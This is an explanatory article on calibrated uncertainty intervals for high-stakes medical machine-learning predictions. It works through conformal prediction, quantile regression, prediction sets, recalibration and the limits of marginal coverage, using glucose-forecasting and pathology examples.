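# Calibrated uncertainty intervals for high-stakes machine-learning predictions, and the limits of model-agnostic wrappers

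## What is a calibrated uncertainty interval, and why does a high-stakes decision need one?

A calibrated uncertainty interval is a range around a prediction that contains the true value at a stated rate, such as nine times in ten. A high-stakes decision needs one because the right action can depend on the range as well as the prediction. Suppose a model forecasts that a patient's blood glucose will be 80 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) in half an hour, and the ward considers treatment below 70. If the model's past errors support a range of 70 to 90, leaving the patient alone is reasonable. If they support a range of 40 to 120, the patient's glucose could fall dangerously low, and a nurse would do better to take a blood sample now than to wait.

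Most machine-learning models give only a single predicted value, such as 80, or attach a measure of confidence that nobody has checked. One way to add a range around that value is to leave the model unchanged and measure its errors on patients whose outcomes are already known. This suits hospitals that use a commercial model they cannot retrain.

### The basic terms

The base model is the trained predictor that produces the 80. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value of a numerical outcome, here the glucose level that a laboratory would measure half an hour later. When the outcome is a category, a prediction set is used instead. This is a list of labels meant to contain the true one, and a longer list means a less certain prediction. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025)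 describes a model that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into nine types. For one image, the prediction set contains two labels, normal colon lining (the correct one) and cancer-associated stroma (a connective tissue found around tumours).

Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval or set contains the true value. Suppose a ward issues 1,000 intervals at a stated rate of 90%. If 903 of them contain the later laboratory value, coverage is 90.3% and the intervals are calibrated, allowing for chance variation. If only 780 do, the intervals are too narrow overall, and the true value falls outside 22% of them, more than twice the 10% that staff were led to expect.

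A wrapper is a procedure outside the base model that adds an uncertainty estimate to its predictions. It needs a calibration set of labelled cases held out from training, because a model's errors on its training cases are usually smaller than its errors on new patients. The best-known wrappers use conformal prediction, which sets the width of the interval from the errors on the calibration set. Borden, Graham‐Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction*, applied such a wrapper to the saved outputs of a network that outlines organs on scans. They did not have to modify the network, and they could change the stated rate without running it again. Other methods build the uncertainty into the predictor, for example by training several networks and measuring how far their answers differ.

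A prediction interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which describes how precisely a study has estimated a fixed quantity, often an average. If a hospital tests the glucose model on 100,000 patients, it can estimate the average error to within a fraction of a mg/dL, but the next patient's glucose may still be 30 mg/dL away from the forecast. Testing more patients can narrow the confidence interval almost to zero, but it doesn't reduce the errors for individual patients, so the prediction interval stays about as wide.

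### Calibration is not accuracy

Probabilities can also be calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Instead of a range, the glucose model might report a 20% chance that the patient's glucose will fall below 70. Glucose should then fall that low in one in five of the patients given that prediction.

When a decision depends on whether a value crosses a threshold, the probability of crossing it can be more useful than an interval. If a missed low does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary treatment, treating is the better choice once the chance of a low exceeds 10%, because at that point the expected harm of waiting (0.1 × 9) equals the expected harm of treating (0.9 × 1). A 90% interval of 70 to 90 does not quite settle this case, because one patient in ten falls outside such an interval and the stated rate does not specify how many of them are below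 70 rather than above 90. A one-sided bound, such as a level that 95% of patients stay above, would fit the question better.

A calibrated model can still be useless. If one in ten patients on a ward develops low blood glucose, a model that gives every patient a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the nurse choose whom to check. A model can also be accurate but badly calibrated, for example if its glucose forecasts miss by only 8 mg/dL on average but come with intervals of plus or minus 3 mg/dL.

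High coverage alone doesn't make an interval useful. An interval of 0 to 1,000 mg/dL contains practically every glucose value a living patient will have, but it is too wide to act on. A procedure can even reach exactly 90% coverage while ignoring all information about the patient, by giving nine patients in ten the range 0 to 1,000 and the tenth a range such as 2 to 3. A comparison of methods must therefore consider interval width, or the number of labels in a prediction set, as well as coverage. Of two methods with equal coverage, the one with narrower intervals is generally more useful. Width should also differ between patients. Someone who has just eaten and injected insulin needs a wider interval than someone who has been fasting and stable all morning.

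More data can narrow a calibrated interval only up to a point. *Uncertainties in outcome modelling in radiation oncology* (Dünger, Mäusel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise and randomness in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, for instance where the data contain few patients of some kind. Data from more patients can reduce epistemic uncertainty. But if the patient's glucose is erratic even given everything the model can observe, the interval will stay wide however much data the developers gather.

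### What the intervals assume

A wrapper uses the size of past errors to set the interval for a new patient, so its coverage depends on how the new patient relates to the old ones. The usual condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. The new patient is then no more likely than any other to have the largest error. Patients drawn at random from one ward over one season roughly meet this condition, but successive readings from a single patient do not, because each reading resembles the one before it and the patient may be steadily improving or worsening.

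Distribution shift is a difference between the data used for calibration and the data encountered in use. Dünger and colleagues describe a hospital that introduces a new protocol for brain MRI scans, after which a model trained on the old scans no longer works as expected, even though the patients may not have changed. Shifts also occur when a model is used at a hospital with different equipment and a different patient population, or when treatment improves over the years.

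Misspecification is a mismatch between what a model or method assumes and how the data arise. A glucose model might assume that its errors follow a bell curve with the same spread all day, when they are larger and lopsided after meals. Intervals computed from that assumption will be too narrow after meals and too wide at night. Misspecification can cause harm even when the data haven't changed, because a model can be wrong about the same ward that supplied its training cases. Dünger and colleagues list modelling assumptions and simplifications as sources of uncertainty in every outcome model, along with the limits of the dataset and the training process.

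### Why a bare prediction is risky in care

Many neural networks give each answer a score that looks like a probability. A network is overconfident when its scores are higher than the share of its answers that are correct. Kladny and colleagues identify this kind of poor calibration as a continuing weakness of medical models. In a clinic, a falsely high score removes the one signal that might have prompted someone to check the answer.

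A good average can give the same false comfort. Borden and colleagues trained a network on 62,234 computed tomography (CT) slices from breast-cancer patients to outline the heart and lungs, so that planners could calculate the radiation dose to each organ. On 376 test scans, the overlap between the network's outlines and the reference outlines averaged 0.924, where 1 is a perfect match. But in 3,409 (28.7%) of the 11,860 slices in which both lungs were outlined, the network outlined a heart where the reference had none. Some of these may be real hearts that clinicians had left unmarked, since outlining practice varied with the side under treatment and changed over the 18 years of data collection. Borden and colleagues think reviewers would struggle to catch even a rate this high in routine checks. The study did not test whether the network's scores were too high, so it is evidence that averages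 can mislead, but not that the network was overconfident in the strict sense.

The uncertainty estimate helped separate the false outlines from the real ones. As Borden and colleagues raised the stated rate from 90% towards 99.5%, the false structures tended to lose their confident pixels faster than the real ones. In the sample where they tried a cut-off, it would have removed 136 of 237 false hearts, but also 94 of 944 real ones. They say the cut-offs still need validation on independent data.

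People are supposed to catch a model's errors, but automation bias makes them less likely to do so. Clinicians with this bias accept a machine's incorrect suggestions instead of exercising their own judgement. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, the World Health Organization warned in 2024 that large multi-modal models, which handle text and images together, can encourage automation bias among health professionals. A busy nurse who sees only a forecast of 80 has no reason to doubt it more than the last patient's forecast, but an interval of 40 to 120 provides one.

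A hospital can also build the uncertainty into its procedures, so that less depends on how each person interprets it. Kladny and colleagues suggest using thresholds to sort patients by whether they need immediate action, further tests or only monitoring. A hospital can also use selective prediction, where the model gives a prediction only when its confidence is high enough and a person handles the other cases. For example, the hospital sepsis-alert system COMPOSER withholds its score for patients unlike those it was trained on.

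### What guidelines and regulators ask for

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a guideline with no legal force, contains the most direct request for calibrated uncertainty in medicine. It sets out 30 practices for trustworthy AI in healthcare, on which 117 experts from 50 countries reached consensus. Under quality control, it states that developers should provide calibrated uncertainty estimates so that users know how much confidence a result deserves. The experts rated the quality-control practice as a whole "recommended" for research tools and "highly recommended" for tools meant for clinical use. Kladny and colleagues write that FUTURE-AI "demands" calibrated uncertainty, which is stronger than the guideline's own "should". The recommendation doesn't specify a method, coverage rate or maximum width. The group had dropped proposals that prescribed specific methods after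 they drew much of the negative feedback in an early survey.

One binding US rule, the Food and Drug Administration's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), sets conditions for wearable glucose sensors that can send readings to automated insulin pumps. For readings below 70 mg/dL, a manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% are within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory measurement. For readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL, more than 70% must be within 15% of the laboratory value, and more than 99% within 40%.

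These conditions set minimum coverage for intervals of fixed width. For a sensor reading of 80, "within 15%" means a true value between about 70 and 94, and "within 40%" means one between about 57 and 133. A sensor can therefore meet the rule and still show 80 for some patients who are already below the treatment threshold. The required percentages also apply to all readings from 70 to 180 taken together, so the rule does not set a rate for readings of exactly 80. The rule applies to sensors that measure current glucose and does not address the harder task of forecasting glucose half an hour ahead.

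A newer binding rule covers machine learning itself. The eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* contains conditions, published in June 2026, for software that takes measurements from medical images and that its maker may update under a pre-agreed plan. The labelling must report test results with confidence intervals and describe situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality. These intervals describe the software's performance over many patients. A radiologist can use them to judge how reliable the product is in general, but they do not give a range for an individual measurement.

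In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI devices more broadly, marked as nonbinding and not for implementation. It recommends confidence intervals on all performance estimates and separate results for important subgroups, such as patients of different ages or images from different equipment. It also warns of data drift, a form of distribution shift in which the systems that produce a device's inputs change over time, possibly without users noticing. An earlier FDA priority list placed the final version in the second tier, which holds documents the agency will publish if resources permit. On 1 October 2026 the agency moved it to the top tier for the coming twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Guidance on generative AI devices is at an earlier stage. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper to collect comments,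 which creates no duties.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already requires manufacturers of devices that diagnose or measure to state the limits of their accuracy. The AI Act of 2024 will also require that the instructions for a high-risk system state its level of accuracy, and that the people who oversee the system be able to stay alert to automation bias, but those duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The accuracy provisions in both laws concern the product as a whole, so a manufacturer could meet them without showing a clinician an interval for an individual patient.

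## How can a wrapper add intervals to a model without retraining it?

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used way to turn a finished model's past errors into a margin for new patients. The name comes from splitting the labelled data into a part for training the base model and a calibration set. A hospital with a commercial glucose model can skip the split because the vendor has already trained the model. The hospital needs only labelled cases of its own that the vendor did not use.

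### Split conformal prediction step by step

The user first chooses an error rate, written α (alpha). For 90% coverage, α is 0.1. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a procedure that comes down to four steps:

1. Hold out n labelled cases that played no part in training the base model.
2. Run the model on each case and compute a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse the true outcome fits the prediction. For a numerical outcome, the simplest score is the absolute error.
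3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
4. For each new patient, report the prediction plus or minus that k-th score.

Suppose a ward has 19 calibration cases for its glucose model, with sorted absolute errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 19, 22 and 31 mg/dL. If α is 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest error is 22, so a forecast of 80 becomes an interval of 58 to 102.

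The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new patient, whose error may be larger than any in the calibration set. It has the most effect when there are few calibration cases. With 10 cases and a 90% target, the formula gives 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the margin is the largest of the 10 errors. That margin covers a new patient 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. Without the "+ 1", the margin would be the 9th smallest error, and coverage would be only 9 in 11, or 82%.

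A finite interval needs at least 9 cases at the 90% level, 19 at 95%, and 99 at 99%. With only eight cases, the formula for a 90% interval gives 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no 9th smallest error among eight. Only an infinite margin then guarantees 90% coverage, so the interval contains every possible glucose value.

Step 4 is a special case of a general rule, which keeps every candidate outcome whose score would be no larger than the k-th calibration score. The rule works with any score, so a user can change the interval's shape by choosing a different one. A one-sided bound suits the glucose decision, so the score could be the forecast minus the true value, which is large only when the forecast was too high. Suppose the forecast was too low in the case with the error of 31 and too high in the case with the error of 22. For a 95% bound, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the margin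 is the largest overestimate, 22. The ward could then report that glucose will stay above 58, and such statements would be right at least 95% of the time.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof relies only on ranks. If we knew the new patient's true glucose, we could compute her error and rank it with the other 19. If the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, and no two errors are equal, her error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes the new case as having "no special status" among the calibration data.

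Her interval contains the true value exactly when her error is no larger than the margin, which is the 18th smallest calibration error. That happens when at most 17 calibration errors are smaller than hers, which puts her error among the 18 smallest of the 20. Each rank has probability 1/20, so the probability of coverage is 18/20, or 90%.

The same argument works for any n and α. Coverage is k/(n + 1), and because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, coverage is at least 1 − α. Rounding up adds less than one, so coverage is also less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 500 calibration cases, a 90% interval therefore has coverage between 90% and 90.2%. If some errors are equal, coverage can exceed this upper limit, but it cannot fall below 90%.

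The proof does not depend on how good the model is. Suppose a software fault adds 100 mg/dL to every forecast. The calibration errors grow to match, and the margin rises from 22 to about 120. The patient whose forecast should have been 80 now has a forecast of 180 and an interval of roughly 60 to 300. Coverage is still 90%, but the interval is more than five times as wide and almost useless. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a more extreme case for labels. If the scores are pure noise, the prediction set is a random selection of labels, just large enough to contain the right one at the stated rate. The guarantee holds for any model and any score, but the sets are small enough to use only when the model is good and the score is well chosen.

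The proof also doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution, and it holds for small calibration sets as well as large ones. The patients don't have to be statistically independent either. For example, patients drawn at random without replacement from a fixed register are exchangeable but not independent, since each draw changes who is left.

The proof does need the score to be a fixed rule that treats the calibration cases and the new case alike. Computing the errors on the model's training cases breaks this condition, because the model has already adjusted to those cases and not to the new one. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes a less obvious violation. A team picks whichever of two models has the smaller error on the calibration set, then uses the same calibration errors to set the margin. The chosen model may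 have had the smaller error partly because it happened to suit those patients, so its errors on them may be too small and the 90% guarantee no longer holds. The team can avoid this problem by choosing the model on one set of labelled cases and setting the margin on another.

The 90% is an average over all patients and all possible calibration sets, so coverage can be much lower in one group of patients. The 90% also depends on exchangeability, although weighted and adaptive versions of the method can tolerate some changes in the data.

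### Intervals that are wider for harder cases

Split conformal prediction with the absolute error needs almost no extra computation, according to *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026), but it gives every case an interval of the same width. The fasting, stable patient and the one who has just eaten both get plus or minus 22 mg/dL, although the second needs a wider interval.

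One remedy is to use a second model to estimate how large errors usually are for each kind of patient, then divide each error by that estimate. Suppose the estimate is 5 mg/dL for the fasting patient and 15 mg/dL for the one who has just eaten, and the k-th smallest of the divided errors is 1.8. Multiplying each estimate by 1.8 gives margins of 9 and 27 mg/dL.

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) points out a weakness in this approach. The second model usually learns from the base model's errors on the cases used to train the base model. A large neural network can fit those cases almost perfectly, so the errors are close to zero and contain little information about which patients are hard to predict. A hospital that wraps a finished model could instead train the second model on its own labelled cases, provided it keeps them separate from the calibration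 set.

Romano and colleagues proposed a different remedy, conformalized quantile regression (CQR). Its base model predicts two bounds for each patient instead of a single value. The outcome should fall below the lower bound 5% of the time and above the upper bound 5% of the time. Such bounds are called quantiles, and a model can learn them through a lopsided penalty. For the upper bound, the penalty is 0.95 for each mg/dL by which the true value exceeds the bound and 0.05 for each mg/dL by which it falls short. Because the penalty per mg/dL is 19 times as large when the true value is above the bound, training raises the bound until only about one value in 20 lies above it. The lower bound uses the same penalty with the two weights swapped.

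The two bounds already form an interval whose width varies between patients, but nothing guarantees that it has 90% coverage. CQR corrects it with the calibration set. The score is the larger of two differences, the lower bound minus the true value and the true value minus the upper bound:

score = max(lower − y, y − upper)

If the predicted range is 65 to 100 and the true glucose is 60, the score is max(5, −40) = 5, because the value lies 5 mg/dL outside the range. If the true glucose is 90, the score is max(−25, −10) = −10, because the value lies 10 mg/dL inside the nearer end. The wrapper takes the k-th smallest score as before and moves both ends of every range outwards by that amount. If that score is 4, the range of 65 to 100 becomes 61 to 104, and a stable patient's range of 75 to 86 becomes 71 to 90. If it is negative, the original ranges were too wide and the wrapper narrows them.

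Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 public datasets, with subjects that included medical spending, bike rentals and the strength of concrete. They repeated each comparison over 20 random divisions of the data and aimed for 90% coverage throughout. The results for neural networks were as follows, with interval length in multiples of the average size of the outcome:

| Method | Average length | Average coverage |
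|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, fixed width | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Split conformal, errors divided by typical size | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Quantile regression without correction | 1.49 | 88.51% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.05% |

At nearly the same coverage, CQR intervals were about a third shorter than fixed-width ones. CQR also gave shorter intervals and better coverage than the uncorrected quantile model, even though that model had more training data because it set none aside for calibration. Part of that advantage probably comes from tuning, since Romano and colleagues adjusted the CQR models' target quantiles but left those of the uncorrected models at 5% and 95%. The uncorrected model's coverage was 88.5%, only modestly short of the 90% target, but they cite earlier work in which quantile networks with poor settings and a 95% target had coverage well below 50%.

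The basic form of CQR limits the total share of misses but not how many fall at each end. For glucose, a value below the interval is more dangerous than one above it. Romano and colleagues also give a version that calibrates each end separately, so that no more than 5% of patients fall below the interval and no more than 5% above it. In their tests, this stronger guarantee lengthened the neural-network intervals from 1.40 to 1.58.

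CQR requires a base model that outputs quantiles, so a hospital whose glucose software shows only a single number cannot use it without training a new model. The hospital can still use fixed-width intervals, or divide the errors by an estimate of their typical size.

### Prediction sets for labels

When the outcome is a category, the simplest score is 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the model's probability for the true label. With 500 calibration cases and α at 0.1, the threshold is the 451st smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the prediction set for a new case contains every label with a probability of at least 0.25.

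Angelopoulos and Bates note that this score produces the smallest sets on average, but it tends to give too little coverage on hard cases and too much on easy ones. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) presents another score designed to reduce this imbalance, used in a method called adaptive prediction sets. This score is the sum of the label probabilities, added from most to least probable, up to and including the true label. If the model gives 0.50 to normal colon lining and 0.30 to stroma, and the tissue is stroma, the score is 0.80.

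For a new image, the wrapper adds labels in the same order until their total reaches the threshold. The table below shows the results of both methods for two invented images of colon tissue, assuming thresholds of 0.75 for the simple score and 0.90 for the adaptive one.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal lining | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Stroma | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Muscle | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Debris | 0.05 | 0.18 |
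| Mucus | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Set from 1 − p(y) | lining, stroma | lining |
| Adaptive prediction set | lining, stroma, muscle | lining, stroma, muscle, debris |

The model is much less certain about image B, since its most probable label has a probability of only 0.30. Yet the simple score gives image B the shorter set, because only one label passes the cut-off of 0.25. A pathologist who took a single label as a sign of confidence would be misled. The adaptive method gives image B four labels, but it also adds one label to the set for image A. Both methods have the same 90% guarantee on average, so the choice depends on whether the user cares more about short sets or about set sizes that reflect the model's uncertainty in each case.

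### From full to split conformal prediction

The rank argument dates back to at least 1941, when the statistician Samuel Wilks used the order of past observations to set limits that would contain a stated share of future ones, without assuming a bell curve. Conformal prediction later added a predictive model and, with it, the nonconformity score.

*Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013), which first appeared in 1998, described the earliest form of the method. It started from the support-vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. Only some of the training cases, called support vectors, determine the boundary. If all the cases are exchangeable, a new case is no more likely than any other to be a support vector. So if only a few cases are support vectors, and giving the new case a certain label would make it one of them, that label is probably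 wrong.

*Machine Learning* (2025) turns this into a measure of confidence for an image that is either "black" or "white". The program tries both labels. If the new image becomes a support vector when labelled black but not when labelled white, the program answers white. If 10 of 200 cases are support vectors under the black label, its confidence in that answer is 1 − 10/200, or 95%.

Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders soon generalised the idea from support vectors to ranks of scores, which let it work with other kinds of model. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version, with the absolute error as its standard score. Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" a year later, while writing a book on the subject with Vovk and Gammerman. Angelopoulos and Bates credit Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues with later popularising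 the method in the United States.

The original version, now called full conformal prediction, uses every labelled case for both training and calibration, but it has to retrain the model for every candidate outcome. It adds the new patient to the data with that outcome, retrains, and keeps the candidate if the new patient's score is not among the largest. Testing every whole-number glucose value from 40 to 400 would take 361 retrainings for a single forecast, whereas the split version trains once for all patients. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* (Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends the full version for small datasets and the split version for large ones. The jackknife+, which Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues published in 2021, is a compromise between the two. It trains one model for each labelled case, leaving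 that case out, and uses the model's error on the omitted case. With 1,000 cases this means 1,000 trainings, but the models can be reused for every future patient. Coverage is usually close to the stated rate, though the proven minimum for a 90% interval is only 80%.

Researchers have been reducing the computation that full conformal prediction requires. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) applies it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 categories. A fast wrapper first discards improbable labels, and the full procedure then runs only on the rest. The error rates of the two stages add up, so a user who wants 90% coverage can allow 0.5% for the first stage and 9.5% for the second. The method also avoids retraining the whole network by updating only a simple classifier that takes the network's output as its input. The procedure adds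 about 30 milliseconds per image.

Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ require access to the training process, so a hospital cannot use them on a sealed commercial product. The main drawback of split conformal prediction is that each case a developer sets aside for calibration is one fewer for training. This matters less to a hospital that cannot train the model, because it has no other use for its labelled cases in building the model.

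### Wrappers that recalibrate probabilities

Some wrappers use the held-out cases to correct a model's probabilities instead of adding an interval or a set.

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to recalibrate a neural network. In its final step, a network converts a raw score for each label into a probability. Temperature scaling first divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit the held-out cases as well as possible. A temperature above 1 lowers an overconfident network's confidence. With two labels and a temperature of 2, for example, a probability of 90% becomes 75%. The order of the labels stays the same, so the model's first choice does not change. But a single temperature can correct only general overconfidence or underconfidence, so it can't fix a network that is overconfident about one disease and underconfident about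 another.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each probability with the share of events among held-out cases with similar scores, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose four cases have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event occurred in the second and fourth. The third case has a higher score than the second but no event, so the method pools the two and gives both a probability of 0.5. The corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The 0 and the 1 each rest on a single case, which shows how easily the method can overfit a small sample.

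Venn–Abers prediction, which dates from 2012, exposes that weakness. It runs isotonic regression twice for each new patient, once assuming the event will not occur and once assuming it will, and reports both probabilities. If a fifth patient with a score of 0.7 joins the four above, the first run gives a probability of 1/3 and the second gives 1. The wide gap shows that four cases are far too few. With thousands of cases, the two probabilities are usually almost equal. Under exchangeability, the probability from the run that assumed the true outcome is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can know in advance which run that is.

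Temperature scaling and ordinary isotonic regression have no comparable guarantee for a finite number of cases, so users have to check the corrected probabilities on further data. Conformal prediction does guarantee how often its sets or intervals contain the truth, even with a finite number of cases, but lets their size vary. Recalibration instead aims for calibrated probabilities, which suit the nurse's treatment decision better than a 90% interval does.

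A hospital can combine temperature scaling with conformal prediction. With only two labels, temperature scaling can change the probabilities but not the conformal sets built from the 1 − p(y) score, because those sets depend only on the order of the scores, which scaling preserves. With more labels, the sets can change. The hospital should then fit the temperature on one group of labelled patients and set the conformal threshold on another, because using the same patients for both would violate the condition that the score is fixed before calibration.

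## What does a 90% guarantee promise, and to whom?

A 90% conformal guarantee promises marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over random draws of both the calibration set and the new patient. But a hospital usually draws one calibration set and keeps using it, and a patient cares more about people like herself than about everyone on the ward. Conditional coverage holds part of the average fixed, such as the calibration set, the patient's age group, or her exact combination of measurements. It can be far below 90% even when marginal coverage is 90%.

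### One hospital, one calibration set

The ward with 19 calibration cases got a margin of 22 mg/dL. If it had drawn 19 other patients from the same population, the 18th smallest error, which sets the margin, might have been 16 or 30. A margin of 16 might cover 80% of all future patients, and a margin of 30 might cover 96%. The guaranteed 90% is the average coverage over every calibration set the ward could have drawn. The ward has only one such set, and it cannot tell from those 19 cases whether its own margin covers at least 90% of future patients.

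The spread of true coverage depends only on n and α, provided that patients are independent draws from one population (a stronger condition than exchangeability) and no two errors are equal. For each of the n calibration patients, the share of the population with smaller errors is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, however good or bad the model is. The true coverage of the chosen margin is the k-th smallest of these n shares, so it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates trace this result to *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012). The mean of this distribution is k/(n + 1), as in the rank argument. When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many cases.

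For a 90% target, the formula gives these values:

| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that true coverage is below 85% | Chance that it is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% | 11% |
| 19 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 20% | 8% |
| 99 | 90.0% | 3.0 points | 6% | 0.3% |
| 999 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With 19 cases, about one calibration in twelve gives the ward true coverage below 80%, so its patients' glucose falls outside the interval more than twice as often as the staff expect. With about 1,000 cases, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider sufficient for most purposes, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

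Kladny and colleagues tested the effect on their images of colon tissue. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images, drew many separate calibration sets of 10, 50 or 200 images from part of the remainder, and used the rest to measure the coverage that each set produced. Average coverage was above 90% at every size, as the theory requires. But with 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, and this shortfall disappeared only with 200. The Beta formula predicts almost the same result, 20% for 10 images and between 1% and 2% for 200. It doesn't depend on the tissue or the network, so other hospitals can expect the same spread from calibration sets of the same size.

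Kladny and colleagues argue that the usual guarantee applies when staff recalibrate with fresh cases before each round of predictions, which no clinic does. When staff calibrate only once, a poor draw of cases affects every later patient. Suppose the ward uses its 19 cases to set intervals for two new patients. If misses were independent, both patients would fall outside their intervals 1% of the time. Because both intervals use the same margin, the probability is 1.4%.

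A different guarantee applies to a single calibration. The user chooses a minimum coverage, such as 90%, and a confidence, such as 95%. Vovk proved that a conformal wrapper can reach that minimum for at least 95% of the calibration sets the user might draw, if the user runs it at a rate sufficiently above the minimum. A simple formula for the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of calibration cases and δ is the accepted chance of drawing a calibration set that gives less than the minimum coverage. With 1,000 cases and δ at 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the hospital would run the wrapper at 93.9%. Vovk's exact calculation, based on the binomial distribution, lowers the required rate to about 91.5%.

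The required rate rises as the calibration set shrinks. With 200 cases, it is about 93.5% by the exact calculation. With fewer than 29 cases, no finite margin is enough, because even the largest of 28 errors gives less than 90% coverage in just over 5% of calibrations. The ordinary guarantee needs only nine cases. If the ward with 19 cases widened its margin to its largest error, 31 mg/dL, it could claim 90% coverage with only 86% confidence.

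Kladny and colleagues consider this stronger guarantee useful only with very large calibration sets, which many clinics cannot collect. That seems too harsh for common conditions, since a hospital with a few hundred cases can have the guarantee if it accepts a moderately wider interval. The objection does hold for rare conditions, and whenever someone divides a large dataset into small parts. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in engineering, in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. Designers who replace a slow simulation with a fast learned model need to know the model's error in each region of an aircraft, but some regions contain few simulated points. Their software builds predictors with a guarantee that applies to the single calibration the engineer has carried out. For large calibration sets, the results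 approach those of the standard method.

### Ninety per cent of which patients?

The 90% guarantee is an average over patients, however large the calibration set is. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. If the prediction sets cover 92% of white patients and 62% of black patients, overall coverage is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 62%, or 90.5%. The clinic meets its guarantee, although 38% of its black patients get a set that doesn't include the right diagnosis.

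Coverage differs between groups because the wrapper uses a single threshold for everyone. It sets that threshold from the pooled scores of all calibration cases, so the largest group has the most influence. If the model makes bigger errors in a small group, the intervals are too narrow for that group and slightly too wide for everyone else. Adding calibration cases brings average coverage closer to 90% but doesn't fix the difference between groups.

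Mehrtens and colleagues at the German Cancer Research Center looked for such imbalances in two sets of medical images. HAM10K is a collection of skin photographs with seven diagnoses, and CAMELYON17 contains 50 digitised slides of lymph-node tissue from five clinics. The researchers cut the slides into small patches and had networks label each patch as tumour or normal. For each collection they trained five networks, then calibrated each one ten times to produce adaptive prediction sets, each time using a random sample of 500 skin images or 1,000 tissue patches. The networks' top predictions were correct for 77.8% of the skin images and 97.6% of the patches.

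On test images from the same sources as the calibration images, overall coverage matched the stated rate in both collections. It fell short at two clinics that had supplied no training images. In the skin collection, coverage varied sharply by diagnosis. It was above the stated rate for nevi, the ordinary moles that are the most common diagnosis, and below it for all six other diagnoses, including melanoma. Clinics need the reverse, because a missed melanoma can kill, while missing a mole is harmless. If 70% of lesions are moles and their coverage is 96%, overall coverage can reach 90% even when coverage for all other lesions averages only 76%.

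A set with a single label looks like a confident diagnosis, and Mehrtens and colleagues found several published studies that kept only such sets in order to raise accuracy. The 90% guarantee does not apply to them separately. It applies to all sets together, and nothing in the method controls how the misses are distributed between short sets and long ones. Mehrtens and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary classifiers that choose between two labels:

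| | Right label alone | Both labels | Wrong label alone | Coverage | Single labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 89% |
| Classifier B | 0% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0% |

Both classifiers have 90% coverage, yet every single-label answer from classifier B is wrong. Real networks do better. In the skin experiment, single-label sets contained the right diagnosis more often than the stated rate. Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network, whose most confident answers tend to be its most accurate. They see no benefit here from using the wrapper over selecting the network's most confident answers.

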